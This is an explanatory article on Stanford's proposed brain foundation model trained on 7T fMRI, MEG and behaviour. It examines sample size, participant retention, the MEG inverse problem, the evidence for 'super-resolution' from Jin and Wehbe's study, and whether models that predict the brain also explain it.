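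Stanford's choice of scanners should help. In Banville's comparison, accuracy rose fastest with recording time for 7T fMRI, followed by MEG. A model needed 57 pictures to pass a low threshold with 7T fMRI, compared with 123 to 522 with 3T fMRI and about 2,300 with MEG. The datasets used different pictures and procedures, and only one came from a 7T scanner, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that an hour in a 7T scanner is more useful than an hour in the 3T scanner that produced the Courtois data.

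### Whom 100 people can represent

A hundred people are plenty for finding responses that nearly everyone shares, such as those to faces or speech, but too few to show how brains differ by age, illness, language and background all at once.

Dividing Stanford's participants by age alone would leave few in each group. The original Human Connectome Project studied adults aged 22 to 35. To cover most other ages, Washington University planned to scan more than 1,300 people aged 5 to 21 and another 1,200 aged 36 to over 100, according to WashU Medicine's *34 million effort aims to image brain from childhood through old age*. If Stanford spread its participants over the same range, it would have about ten for each decade of age. Dividing each decade by sex would leave about five per group, and one unusual person could then noticeably shift the group's average.

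Rare conditions are harder still, because a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody with a condition that affects 1% of the population. Recruiting patients deliberately could fix this, but each one would take a healthy volunteer's place, and a few patients can't show how much a disease varies. It might be better to train the shared model on healthy people, then adapt it with shorter scans from separate groups of patients. This would work only if diseased brains differ from healthy ones in ways that a short scan can reveal.

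Language poses a similar problem. The first campaign asks people to describe what they have seen, and if they all do so in English, the model will learn how English speakers process English. Adding three or four native speakers of each of several other languages would reveal large differences but not subtle ones.

The sample won't be random either. Participants have to live near Stanford, have many free hours and tolerate lying still in a narrow tube. Certain metal implants would rule people out for safety. People with severe depression or advanced dementia might be unable to complete 140 hours of recording, although helping patients is one of the project's eventual aims. Stanford has not published its recruitment criteria, so it is unclear how far it will try to correct for this.

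### Getting people to come back

In the Natural Scenes Dataset, eight people agreed to look at thousands of photographs in a 7T scanner over 40 sessions. Only four completed all 40, as Banville and colleagues note, though the others completed at least 30. Individual Brain Charting, the collection Meta used to check TRIBE v2's in-silico experiments, began with twelve people in 2014. Its latest release covers eleven, with up to 40 hours of fMRI each. Volunteers can therefore stay with a demanding study for years, but nobody has asked 100 people for 140 hours each. These earlier groups were also small enough that researchers could get to know every participant.

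A session of the Natural Scenes Dataset produced about an hour of recordings. At that rate, each Stanford participant would need 140 sessions, or roughly one every 13 days for five years. The pace is manageable, but over five years students graduate, and other people move away, fall ill or lose interest. If a tenth of the remaining participants dropped out each year, 59 of the original 100 would be left at the end.

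The team could shorten the commitment by having each person complete all the recordings within a year, with 20 new people each year. But the plan to learn from each campaign before designing the next suggests that the campaigns will run one after another. If so, only people who stay to the end can take part in all ten. Replacing people who leave would keep the total near 14,000 hours, but fewer brains would have data on every kind of task. A model with a separate final layer for each person, like TRIBE v2, can still learn from people with incomplete data, but it would have fewer examples of how memory, language and movement work together in the same brain.

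Some of the recorded hours will be less useful than others, because people get drowsy in the dark, their attention wanders, and they move, which blurs the small voxels of a 7T scan. Shorter sessions and breaks would help, but would require more visits. Researchers also need some of the scanner time to record anatomy. In an earlier project with long scans, they spent 3.5 hours on each person's brain structure, in addition to six hours of tasks and at least five of rest, according to The Transmitter's *Lengthy scans yield detailed maps individual brains*.

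Scanner time could be as scarce as volunteers. If the recording hours were split evenly, each machine would have to record for 27 hours a week. If preparing a participant takes half an hour for every hour recorded, each machine would be busy for about 40 hours a week, all year round. That would rise to about 50 hours if ethics approval, recruitment and the final analysis left only four years for recording. Other researchers will also want to use the MEG system, which is in a shared laboratory. Mayerhoff and Collins list the psychology and neurology departments, the education school and a music research centre among those that helped to pay for it.

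Banville and colleagues estimated typical prices of $1,093 an hour for 7T fMRI and $550 for MEG. At those prices, 7,000 hours on each machine would cost about $11.5 million, not including participants' time, data analysis or computing. Stanford owns its scanners, so its costs may be quite different.

Scanning at night is one way to get more hours for less money. The Transmitter describes researchers who paid $50 an hour instead of more than $600 by starting at midnight. At Stanford, night scans would also leave the scanners free for other users during the day. But a volunteer watching a film at one in the morning is more likely to fall asleep, and a model trained on that recording would learn the wrong response to the film.

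## Can two kinds of scan be combined into a sharper picture?

The Stanford team proposes that a model trained to match fMRI, MEG and behaviour will show brain activity in finer detail than either kind of scan records. The most direct evidence comes from Jin and Wehbe, who combined fMRI and MEG scans of people listening to stories. Their model partly predicted what electrodes recorded in surgical patients, but the experiment didn't show that this was because they combined the scans.

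The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute calls the proposal its super-resolution hypothesis, and hopes for a model "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". A modest version would combine the spatial detail of fMRI with the timing of MEG. Seda Akibiyik, a postdoctoral scholar who works on the data collection, told Chan that with only one scanner "you're losing out on important aspects", and few neuroscientists would disagree. But the institute makes the much bolder claim that it expects an "even higher resolution" than that of the recordings. Even the modest version is difficult, because many different patterns of brain activity can produce the same MEG readings.

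### The inverse problem

At any instant, a simple equation connects the currents in the cortex to the MEG readings:

m = Ls

Here s lists the strength of the current at each point on the cortex, and m lists the sensor readings. L, called the lead field, is a table showing how much a current at each point affects each sensor. Researchers calculate L from the laws of magnetism and an MRI scan of the person's head. They could use it to calculate m if they knew s, but they have to work out s from m, which is called the inverse problem.

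In a simple example with two sensors and three points, one sensor picks up currents at points 1 and 2 equally, and the other picks up currents at points 2 and 3 equally. A current of 2 at point 1 alone gives readings of 2 and 0. Currents of 1, 1 and −1 at the three points give the same readings (the minus sign means that the current flows the opposite way). Subtracting the second set of currents from the first gives 1, −1, 1, a pattern that has no effect on either sensor. A researcher could add any amount of this pattern to a correct answer, and the result would still fit the data.

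Jin and Wehbe had 306 sensors and 8,196 points. At least 7,890 dimensions of s, or independent ways the activity can vary, therefore have no effect on the sensors at any given instant. Most points would produce a detectable signal if they were active alone, but many combinations of currents cancel out at every sensor.

In practice, researchers can recover even less than would be expected from these numbers. *An Analysis of How Spatiotemporal Dynamic Models of Brain Activity Could Improve* (2015) explains that the brain's magnetic fields spread widely across the scalp, so neighbouring sensors record largely the same information.

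More sensors help up to a point. *Towards a 384-channel magnetoencephalography system based on optically pumped magnetometers* describes a wearable system with more than 300 channels and reports that the extra channels improved its spatial resolution. But 384 readings would still leave at least 7,812 dimensions of brain activity unmeasured. Stanford's 144 sensors would leave 8,052 if each supplied one reading.

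Even a perfect map of the field outside the head would not determine the currents inside it, according to *The effect of spatial sampling on the resolution* (2023). Some currents produce no field outside the head. The standard example, cited in *A Minimum Assumption Approach to MEG Sensor Array Design* (2023), is a current pointing straight outwards from the centre of a perfectly symmetrical sphere. A head is only roughly a sphere, but currents at the crests of the brain's folds point towards the scalp and are hard to detect for the same reason.

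### How other information narrows the possibilities

Researchers have to add information from other sources, usually starting with anatomy. The currents that MEG detects flow roughly at right angles to the surface of the cortex. An MRI scan shows where that surface is and which way it faces, so researchers need to estimate only the strength of the current at each point, not its direction.

fMRI adds a slow reading for each location. In the example with three points, it would show whether one point had been active or all three, which settles the matter. It can't settle the order of events, however. If two patches of cortex respond within half a second of each other and have nearly the same effect on the MEG sensors, researchers can't tell from either scan which patch responded first.

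A shared stimulus can sometimes solve this. Suppose one patch responds to voices and the other to music. Over several hours of film, voices and music often occur separately, so the fMRI recordings show which patch responds to which. The MEG recordings show that the response to voices comes after 100 milliseconds and the response to music after 150. A model trained on both can match each delay to the right patch, although neither scanner recorded that pairing. But if both patches respond to every voice, one slightly before the other, no film can separate their responses.

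Recording many people also helps. Everyone's cortex folds differently, so currents that cancel out in one head may not in another. If five people's brains did the same thing at corresponding points, MEG would supply 5 × 306 = 1,530 readings of the same activity, leaving at least 6,666 silent dimensions instead of 7,890. With 100 people and 144 sensors, Stanford would have 14,400 readings, more than the number of points. The real gain would be smaller, because brains do not behave identically and many of the readings would overlap.

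Stanford would also use behaviour. If a participant reports noticing the dog in a clip, information about the dog must have reached the parts of the brain that produce speech, so a model in which that information never gets beyond the visual areas would be wrong. Behaviour reveals much less about exactly where the activity was.

All these constraints reduce the number of possible answers, but none of them measures the silent dimensions. The model fills those in from its assumptions, and the result can look equally detailed whether the assumptions are right or wrong. *Data-driven cortical clustering to provide a family of plausible solutions* (2018) tested the extremely strict assumption that only one connected region was active, with uniform activity throughout, and found that several different regions could still explain the same data. *Current Source Localization Using Deep Prior with Depth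 Weighting* (2022) warns that a wrong assumption about how the currents are distributed can also cause large errors.

fMRI can itself be a misleading guide. A short burst in which thousands of neurons act together can produce a clear magnetic field while barely changing the blood flow. Hours of uncoordinated activity can do the opposite. A model that assumes both signals come from the same currents may then put the activity in the wrong place.

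### Jin and Wehbe's experiment

Jin and Wehbe of Carnegie Mellon University used a cooled MEG machine to record five people as they listened to 27 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, lasting more than seven hours in total. For fMRI, they used public recordings of eight other people who had heard the same stories in a 3-tesla scanner. They trained the model on 21 of the stories and kept four for testing.

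Fifty times a second, the program describes the story with 852 numbers. Most of them represent the meaning of the current word in context and come from GPT-2, an early language model. The rest represent the speech sound and the loudness at different pitches. A transformer processes the last ten seconds of this description and outputs 256 numbers. The source layer then converts these into an estimated current at each of the 8,196 points on an average brain. A fixed calculation adapts the estimate to the shape of each participant's brain.

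Two output models turn this one estimate into a prediction for each scanner. For MEG, the program multiplies the estimated currents by the participant's L. For fMRI, it takes the size of the fluctuations at each point, regardless of the current's direction, and blurs them over several seconds to imitate the blood flow. Training adjusts the shape of the blur but keeps L fixed. It starts with MEG only, so that the model learns the timing, and later gives both scans equal weight. An estimate that fits the MEG recordings but has the activity in the wrong place should then predict the fMRI data poorly.

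Because the transformer passes on only 256 numbers, every estimate is a mixture of 256 learned patterns of current. The inverse problem remains even though there are fewer patterns than sensors, because the MEG recordings can't fully determine the patterns themselves. If any pattern also included currents that MEG can't detect in any of the five heads, the model's MEG predictions would stay the same. Only the fMRI recordings and the assumptions built into the model can rule out such additions.

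The table gives the average correlation between predictions and recordings for the test stories, with the range across participants in brackets. The comparison models are linear, and each was trained on data from one person and one scanner.

| Recording | Combined model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, sensors over the temporal lobes (5 people) | 0.083 (0.054 to 0.109) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.074) |
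| fMRI, best-predicted quarter of the points (8 people) | 0.194 (0.130 to 0.236) | 0.220 (0.139 to 0.268) |

The combined model scored higher on MEG for all five people and slightly lower on fMRI for all eight. The MEG scores are low mainly because the noise in the recordings was about ten times as large as the signal. At that noise level, even a perfect model would score only about 0.14 on the test, which compared predictions with the average of two recordings. The combined model reached roughly 60% of that score, or somewhat less if the sensors over the temporal lobes were less noisy than the others.

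Jin and Wehbe think the MEG predictions improved because a transformer can capture responses that are not simple weighted sums. They suggest that the fMRI predictions got worse because every participant shares one source estimate, which doesn't allow for people using slightly different areas. Both explanations are plausible, but the first doesn't involve fMRI, so the comparison with linear models can't show whether the fMRI recordings improved the MEG predictions. Testing that would require comparing the combined model with the same transformer trained on MEG alone.

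The combined picture is also coarser than the original scans. Jin and Wehbe reduced the MEG data to 50 readings a second, so the model's time steps are 20 milliseconds long. If the cortex has an area of about 2,000 square centimetres, the model's 8,196 points on it are about 5 mm apart. The study therefore tested the modest version of Stanford's hypothesis, that a model can combine good timing with good location, but not whether a model can show finer detail than the scans.

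### Simulated brains and real electrodes

Nobody knows the true currents in a healthy person's brain, so Jin and Wehbe first tested the model on artificial ones. They generated currents from the story descriptions, with different delays for sounds and words, and calculated the MEG and fMRI signals that these would produce. They added different amounts of noise, trained the model on the signals, and compared its estimates with the original currents. At every noise level, the model was more accurate in both space and time than an older method that uses fMRI to decide where MEG activity is likely to be.

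The test gave the new model an advantage, though. The artificial currents came entirely from the same descriptions of the story that the model receives as input, while the older method does not use the story. Much of the activity in a real brain is unrelated to the story, and a model that receives only the story cannot recover that activity.

The test on patients was more realistic. Jin and Wehbe gave the trained model the 30-minute podcast that the nine epilepsy patients had heard, and used the current it estimated at the point nearest each electrode as the prediction. They had not trained the model on the patients' data. The predictions correlated significantly with the recordings at 916 of the 1,268 electrodes (72%), and were best along a groove in the temporal lobe that is important for understanding speech.

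Chance would produce about 63 significant results at the usual threshold, so the model clearly predicted something real, in new people and with a different instrument. But a significant correlation can be very small. The model makes 90,000 estimates in 30 minutes. Even if only 3,600 of them counted as independent, a correlation of about 0.03 would be significant but would explain 0.1% of the variance.

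In a more demanding test, the model had to identify which of two one-minute recordings from an electrode matched its prediction. It did better than chance at 683 electrodes, or 54%. A prediction that fell whenever the recording rose also counted as a match. This is reasonable, because the direction of an electrode's signal depends partly on its position, but it means the test did not check whether the model predicted the direction of the current correctly.

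Jin and Wehbe then trained the combined model on up to 20 minutes of the patients' podcast data, so it could learn how the estimated currents relate to each electrode. It did consistently better than a linear model trained directly on the same minutes of podcast and electrode recordings. This is useful for anyone with only a few minutes of data from a patient. However, the combined model had already trained on hours of scans from 13 people.

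None of these results shows that the model put the activity in the right place. Many areas involved in hearing follow the rhythm of speech, so an estimate from a point 2 cm away might predict an electrode's signal just as well. A convincing test of location would need to show that the point nearest to an electrode predicts its signal best. Surface electrodes also pool the activity of many neurons, so even perfect predictions would not mean that the model could match recordings from single cells.

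### What fMRI can do without MEG

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Jin and Wehbe's study, successful or failed. The closest follow-up is *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*, by Aditya Vaidya and colleagues, who predicted recordings from the same nine patients without using MEG. Their speech network had extra training on fMRI from three people who each listened to 18 to 20 hours of stories.

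The fMRI scanner took an image every two seconds, so it could not follow any change faster than one cycle every four seconds. Yet the extra training reduced the prediction error for the fast part of the electrode signal by 0.6%, compared with 1.16% for the slow part. When Vaidya's team reduced the fMRI data to one reading every four seconds, the electrode predictions were about as good as before.

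The fast detail must come from the soundtrack, which the speech network processes many times a second. The network learns from fMRI only which features of speech matter to the brain. This weakens the case for super-resolution, because a model can predict fast electrode signals without learning the timing of brain activity from MEG. Jin and Wehbe's model also receives the soundtrack, which may explain some of its success with the electrodes. However, the improvements in Vaidya's study were small and it tested only speech, so MEG could still add a lot.

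Other groups are training single networks on several kinds of recording. *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) lists both Brain-OF, a model for fMRI, EEG and MEG that appeared this year, and a project that converts one kind of recording into another. Conversion could help when a patient can have only one of the scans. But a network can learn that certain MEG signals tend to accompany certain fMRI signals without identifying the currents that caused both. Stanford hasn't said whether its model will have anything like Jin and Wehbe's source layer, which forces both predictions to come from one estimate of the currents.

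### Recording with one scanner after the other

Stanford will record the same people with both scanners, whereas Jin and Wehbe had to combine scans of different people. This removes one important source of error, since the team can fit both scans to the shape of each person's brain. But the scans will still come from separate sessions, and a brain's responses vary from one session to the next.

Some differences between the two sessions are random, such as how tired the person is or what stray thoughts they have. Only one scanner records each of these states, so the model cannot combine two views of them. It can sharpen only what the sessions have in common, which is mostly the response to the film and the task. More hours of recording will average out the random differences, but they won't give a clearer picture of a passing thought.

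Other differences between the scans are systematic, so more hours of scanning won't remove them. Participants have to lie still in the loud MRI scanner but can sit up in the quiet MEG room. In a model, the effects of noise or posture could look like a difference between blood flow and magnetic fields.

Memory is probably the bigger problem. Participants already know what happens in a clip the second time, and brain responses to repeated material are often weaker. Repetition also changes the tasks in Campaign 01. A participant who has already described a scene may remember the description instead of working it out again, and a question about whether a face is familiar has a different answer the second time.

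Suppose everyone has the fMRI session first, and an area involved in surprise responds only half as strongly in the MEG session. The model has to fit a strong fMRI signal and a weak magnetic field with one set of currents. Since L is fixed, it might do so by moving some of the activity to a spot where currents are harder to detect, which would produce a detailed but wrong map.

The team can design the experiment to reduce these problems. If half of the participants start with MEG and half with fMRI, the effect of repetition won't be confused with the difference between the scanners. The team could measure the effect of repetition directly by showing some clips twice in the same scanner. It could also show each person different clips in the two scanners, so that nobody sees a clip twice, and let the model connect the sessions through what the clips have in common. But then it couldn't directly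 compare one person's MEG and fMRI responses to the same clip. A long gap between the sessions would let memories fade, although participants would still remember striking scenes.

Researchers could also record EEG inside the MRI scanner, which captures both signals at the same moment. EEG locates activity less precisely than MEG because the skull blurs the electrical signals, and the scanner adds strong interference. But even a few such sessions could show how much the model loses by using recordings made at different times.

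### A test that could refute the hypothesis

Testing the super-resolution hypothesis requires electrodes, because many different patterns of current fit the same fMRI and MEG scans. Even a model that predicts new scans well would not be enough to confirm it.

A good test would start with epilepsy patients who are about to receive electrodes for medical reasons. They would watch clips in fMRI and MEG scanners before the operation, and different clips afterwards while the electrodes record. The researchers would train the same network on fMRI alone, on MEG alone and on both, using the same total hours of data so that the combined version doesn't perform better simply because it had more. They would then use all three versions to predict the electrode recordings without further training.

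The most informative electrodes would be pairs about a centimetre apart whose patches of cortex respond at different times, say 40 milliseconds apart, but affect the MEG sensors in nearly the same way. fMRI can separate the two patches and MEG can separate the two times, so a model has to combine both to predict which patch responds first. With 100 such pairs, a model that guessed would get about 50 right, and would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time.

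If the combined version did no better on these pairs than the version trained on fMRI alone, even the modest form of the hypothesis would fail, at least for these brain areas and this amount of data. The same would be true if estimates from points 2 cm away predicted the electrode recordings as well as those from the nearest point. The researchers should choose the pairs and the passing score before seeing any predictions, because with more than a thousand electrodes it is easy to find some that fit.

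A model would have to do much more to rival invasive recordings. If a patient watches a clip twice and the two recordings from an electrode have a correlation of 0.5, the model's prediction should have a correlation of at least 0.5 with either recording. This standard is lenient, because the noise ceiling would be 0.71.

Even a model that passed could substitute only for the average response to a clip. To recover what was different about one viewing, such as a lapse of attention, it would also need the person's MEG or fMRI recording from that viewing as an input. The researchers could use the electrodes to check how much of the difference the model got right.

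## Does a model that predicts the brain explain it?

A model can predict brain activity accurately and still work very differently from the brain. Yamins argues that this is unlikely when a network has learned a difficult task that brains also perform, because such tasks have few solutions. Critics reply that a network can predict well by using features that only correlate with the ones the brain responds to. The dispute matters for Stanford because the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises a deeper "fundamental understanding of the human brain" as well as better care.

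### The argument from hard tasks

Yamins developed the argument with Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Brains have to perform hard tasks, such as recognising an object from any angle in a cluttered scene. Evolution and learning have shaped them to do this well.
2. A hard task has few solutions. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories.
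3. Training pushes an artificial network towards one of these few solutions, much as evolution and learning pushed the brain.
4. If a network performs the task and also predicts the brain's responses, it probably works in a similar way.

Cao and Yamins call the second step the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. By this definition, A can't have more solutions than B, and they accept that the principle is a tautology. But even a few solutions can differ greatly. If 1,000 designs can tell the shapes apart and only ten of those can recognise photographs, the ten might have little else in common. The argument works only if the solutions are alike, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

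The evidence that the networks and the brain are alike comes from networks that Yamins's group tested in 2014. These were trained only to name objects, yet they predicted activity in the visual cortex. Cao and Yamins say this would be a kind of miracle if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common. Untrained networks made worse predictions, and so did an idealised model that was given the category of every object. The correct categories were therefore not enough to predict the neurons' activity, and it helped to use a network that computed them from the picture.

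This kind of explanation accounts for why the brain is the way it is. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond to edges, and a short formula describes fairly well which edges each neuron responds to most. A network that learns to recognise objects develops similar edge detectors in its early layers, without anyone building them in. This suggests that V1 detects edges because object recognition in later stages depends on them. Cao and Yamins add that some features of the brain may be accidents of evolution or side effects of how brains grow. There is no reason to expect a network trained on the same task to share those features.

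Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since formalized part of the argument. They start with two networks that match loosely in two successive layers, meaning that a weighted sum of one network's units can reproduce each unit of the other. They proved that if the task is hard enough, many individual units must also match one to one, apart from their scale. The share that match is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the minimum number any network needs in that layer to solve the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 700, at least 70% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network.

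Another theorem covers "minimal" networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them match in the last layer, the match almost always extends back through the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between brains and networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. Nobody knows whether real brains are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution would favour minimal brains because they use less energy, but a brain might also keep spare neurons in case some are damaged.

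### Do good models resemble one another?

If hard tasks have few solutions, the best vision networks should resemble both the brain and each other. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks, including one trained with Counterfactual World Modeling, the method from Yamins's laboratory. The brain data came from fMRI scans of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second clips. In most visual areas, several networks with different designs and training matched the scans about equally well. By one common measure, the best of them matched a person's scans at least as closely as another person's scans did.

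The team then applied a stricter test, checking whether the networks reproduced each visual area's characteristic pattern of similarity to all the others, which is much the same from person to person. A layer that works like V1, for example, should be similar to V1 and less similar to areas that handle more complex features. None of the networks reproduced these patterns as well as another human brain did. Meta's V-JEPA 2, the family of networks with the highest overall scores, failed in most areas.

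Höfling and colleagues suggest that a model could moderately match the brain without sharing its method. Natural scenes are full of regularities, such as long edges and smooth surfaces, that any good vision system will pick up, and the match may reflect little more than that. Yamins and Nayebi, by contrast, consider the search for the right way to compare models with brains "a bit moot", because on hard enough tasks a loose match guarantees a strict one. The two papers are compatible if today's networks don't meet the theorems' conditions, but then researchers can't yet use the theorems to judge how brain-like a particular network is.

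Stanford faces a further difficulty, because the appeal to miracles works only if the network has not trained on brain recordings. When a task-trained network resembles the brain, Yamins told Weiler, "that gives us a theory of the brain", namely that the brain works as if it were optimised for that task. He described training on recordings as a move from a theoretical science to an empirical one. It should produce better predictions, but a match with brain recordings is unsurprising when the network was trained to match them.

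Stanford could still use part of the original argument, because its network is due to learn from video first. The team could measure how well the network predicts the scans before any training on brain data, and then how much training on the recordings improves those predictions. Only the first measurement would be evidence that the brain and the network arrived at similar solutions.

### Letters and sounds

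Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, including areas that process the basic sounds of speech. Toneva (2026) explains in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that words with more letters usually have more sounds. The auditory cortex responds to the sounds, and the text model contains information about the number of letters, which predicts that activity nearly as well as the sounds do.

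| Word | Letters | Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3 |
| planet | 6 | 6 |
| elephant | 8 | 7 |
| box | 3 | 4 |
| though | 6 | 2 |

In an ordinary story, most words are like the first three in the table. An encoding model that gives a large weight to the number of letters will therefore do well, even on a new story, because words with more letters tend to have more sounds there too, so testing on held-out stories can't expose the mistake. A researcher could expose it with a list of words like "though" and "planet". The model would predict the same response to both, but the auditory cortex has two sounds to process in "though" and six in "planet".

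Toneva's team confirmed the explanation by locating and disrupting the model's information about word length, after which the model could no longer predict the auditory cortex. But they were suspicious only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In an area whose function is unknown, researchers could easily mistake a similar coincidence for a discovery.

Many features of Stanford's films would tend to occur together. Faces usually appear with voices, for example, and sudden loud noises often come with fast movement. More hours of similar films would make the model's predictions more precise, but these features would still tend to occur together.

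### Prediction without mechanism

Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University objected more broadly in the journal Neuron in 2025 that accurate prediction alone doesn't amount to a scientific explanation. They expect foundation models to be very useful for analysing brain data, but say researchers must also connect the models' computations with mechanisms in the brain. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*. She thinks it extremely unlikely that AI systems do exactly what people do, but also fairly unlikely that the two have nothing in common. If researchers could work out a theory of the AI system, that theory would become a candidate theory of the brain.

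An experiment from physics shows that a model can predict accurately without understanding what it predicts. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, as The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* recounts. It predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to infer the force of gravity behind the orbits, and its answers implied a different law for each subset of the data. The network had learned rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems in its training data, rather than a single law like Newton's, which also covers falling apples, tides and rockets.

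The comparison is somewhat unfair to brain models, because the brain may have no short law to find. Cao and Yamins expect none, since evolution and learning tend to produce complicated results. Even in V1, a deep network predicts neurons' responses better than the short formula, but nobody can work out its predictions in their head. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta argues that this trade-off is general, and that more accurate models give scientists less understanding.

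Xiao-Jing Wang, a neuroscientist at New York University, wants to avoid the trade-off by building the brain's anatomy into the model. In *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (2026), a review written during a sabbatical at Stanford, Wang argues that foundation models will succeed in neuroscience only if they lead researchers to mechanisms. Researchers currently match network layers to brain areas by checking which fit best. In one study of human vision, the order of the layers correlated only moderately (about 0.6) with the anatomical order of the areas. Most vision networks also pass signals in only one direction, whereas the cortex has many connections that run backwards. Wang proposes building a model from measured connections and known cell types, then training it on tasks.

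One of Wang's examples is a network that plays a card-sorting game. The player has to match cards by colour or shape and work out from feedback when the rule has changed. The network includes three types of inhibitory cell. When the researchers switched off one type, the network's performance fell to chance. This suggests that these cells help the brain switch between rules, which researchers could test by silencing the same cells in an animal. Researchers could not derive such a specific hypothesis from the scans behind Stanford's model, because the scans don't distinguish between types of cell.

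### Opening the model

Defenders of black-box models can reply that the models are easy to inspect. A researcher can read the activity of every artificial unit, switch off any group of them, restore the network and repeat the experiment a million times. Researchers cannot do all of this with a brain. Toneva therefore treats AI models as "model organisms", like mice or fruit flies, which scientists also use without having designed them. The letters-and-sounds example supports both sides, since the model's prediction was misleading but the researchers could find out why by inspecting the model.

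Toneva's team also trains language models further on brain recordings of people listening to stories. The resulting models predict the responses of new people to new stories, and they rely on more than word length. Researchers have yet to identify some of the speech features the models use, so analyzing them could suggest new hypotheses about the auditory cortex. These results are encouraging for Stanford, which plans to train on brain recordings at a much larger scale.

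In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of the model of the mouse visual cortex from Tolias's laboratory. They showed it moving stripes and flowing patterns, and compared its units at each stage with neurons in mice. A middle stage, which combines the current picture with earlier ones, separated the patterns much as the visual cortex does. But an early stage contained a group of units that were strongly active whatever the pattern, unlike any group of neurons in the mouse data. The last stage achieved its accuracy with many specialised units, which the researchers considered biologically implausible. They call the model a "partial digital twin", and its accuracy score alone would not have shown which parts to trust.

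Taking a network apart has limits too. To understand a circuit completely, researchers may have to test every combination of its units, according to The Transmitter's *Trading places*, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts can mislead, because switching off a group of units sometimes changes the network's behaviour in the way a researcher expects even though the function doesn't reside in that group. Stanford's planned network has far more than 300 units, so its researchers will be able to test particular hypotheses about it but not map it completely.

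### New predictions that brains confirmed

TRIBE v2 reproduced known results about faces and places. A model contributes more if it predicts something unknown and a later recording confirms it, which has happened in several cases.

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that would make chosen sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, respond more strongly than they did to natural images. When the team showed the images to macaques, many of the sites responded as the network had predicted. Yamins and Nayebi cite the study as an example of the practical control that accurate models may allow.

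Tolias's group did something similar with mice in the same year. Its network generated the image that should excite each V1 neuron most. Many of these images contained corners, checkerboards and other patterns more complicated than the edges in textbooks, and the real neurons responded more strongly to them than to simple edges. This discovery about the mouse brain would have been very hard to make by trying images at random.

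The nearest precedent for Stanford's project is a 2024 fMRI study in people by Greta Tuckute and colleagues. They fitted an encoding model to scans of people reading 1,000 sentences, then used it to find new sentences that should strongly excite or quieten the brain's language areas. Scans of other volunteers confirmed both kinds of prediction. Using a model to choose what to test is one of the uses Yamins has in mind. He told Weiler that he expects neuroscientists increasingly to form and test hypotheses on a model before they collect data.

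In all three studies, the researchers pushed the model towards extreme responses, where a model that relied on the wrong features would probably have failed. The successes are therefore better evidence for the model than a high score on another film. But they mainly show which stimuli the neurons prefer, and show much less about how the brain produces that preference.

Models built from anatomy have made successful predictions of a different kind. A 2015 model of the macaque cortex, which Wang helped to develop, predicted that activity fades quickly in sensory areas and lasts longer in higher cortical areas. According to Wang's review, recordings of single neurons in monkeys and mice support this. The first monkey study came out in 2014, before the model, so only later results, such as the mouse results from 2024, can count as confirmed predictions.

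Another of Wang's models makes a prediction that is still open. When a monkey wrongly reports seeing a faint stimulus, average activity in part of the prefrontal cortex appears to rise gradually. The model predicts that activity jumps at a different moment in each trial, and that averaging smooths out the jumps. Recordings from single trials could refute this prediction and the mechanism the model proposes.

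### What would count as an explanation

One definition of a causal explanation, given in *Trading places*, is a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and can also cause headaches. A computer could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve, but curing the headaches would not bring the Parkinson's symptoms back, because the improvement comes from dopamine, which the drug increases. Three kinds of test would help to distinguish causes from correlations in a brain model.

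Researchers need controlled stimuli, in which features that normally occur together appear separately. Stanford's first campaign does this for attention if people watch the same scene while attending to different things. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute has not announced similar controls for the scenes. Cao and Yamins advise against reducing tasks to their simplest form because easy tasks have too many solutions, but they acknowledge that realistic tasks are harder to control. The team could get both realism and control by choosing natural clips carefully. For example, clips with an unseen narrator or a conversation seen but not heard through a window would separate voices from faces.

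Stanford's planned comparison with simpler models can show whether size helps, but not why. A better comparison would use two models that predict brain activity equally well for different reasons. The team could run both on 10,000 ten-second clips, pick the 100 on which their predictions differ most, and scan people watching those, which would take about 17 minutes per person. If one model relied on letters and the other on sounds, the chosen clips would be full of words like "though", whose spelling doesn't match their sound.

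Testing whether the model succeeds outside its training conditions is the best-covered part of the plan, since the team intends to test it on held-back conditions and on recordings from other laboratories. Meta already advertises predictions for new people, languages and tasks. How much we can learn from such a test depends on what changes. Another English-language film would preserve the link between letters and sounds, but a French film would weaken it because French has many silent letters ("eaux" has four letters and one sound).

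None of these tests changes the brain itself. Doing so would be the most direct way to find out whether the model has captured causes, but Stanford has not announced any brain recordings of people during magnetic stimulation or after they take a drug.

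## Could the model guide diagnosis and treatment?

The Stanford team hopes that doctors will eventually use the model to diagnose brain disorders, aim magnetic stimulation and choose drugs. But a model trained on recordings of people watching films can't learn from them what stimulation or a drug does to the brain. The nearest clinical evidence comes from epilepsy surgery, where researchers use a different kind of model. Results are not yet available from the main trial of whether that model helps patients.

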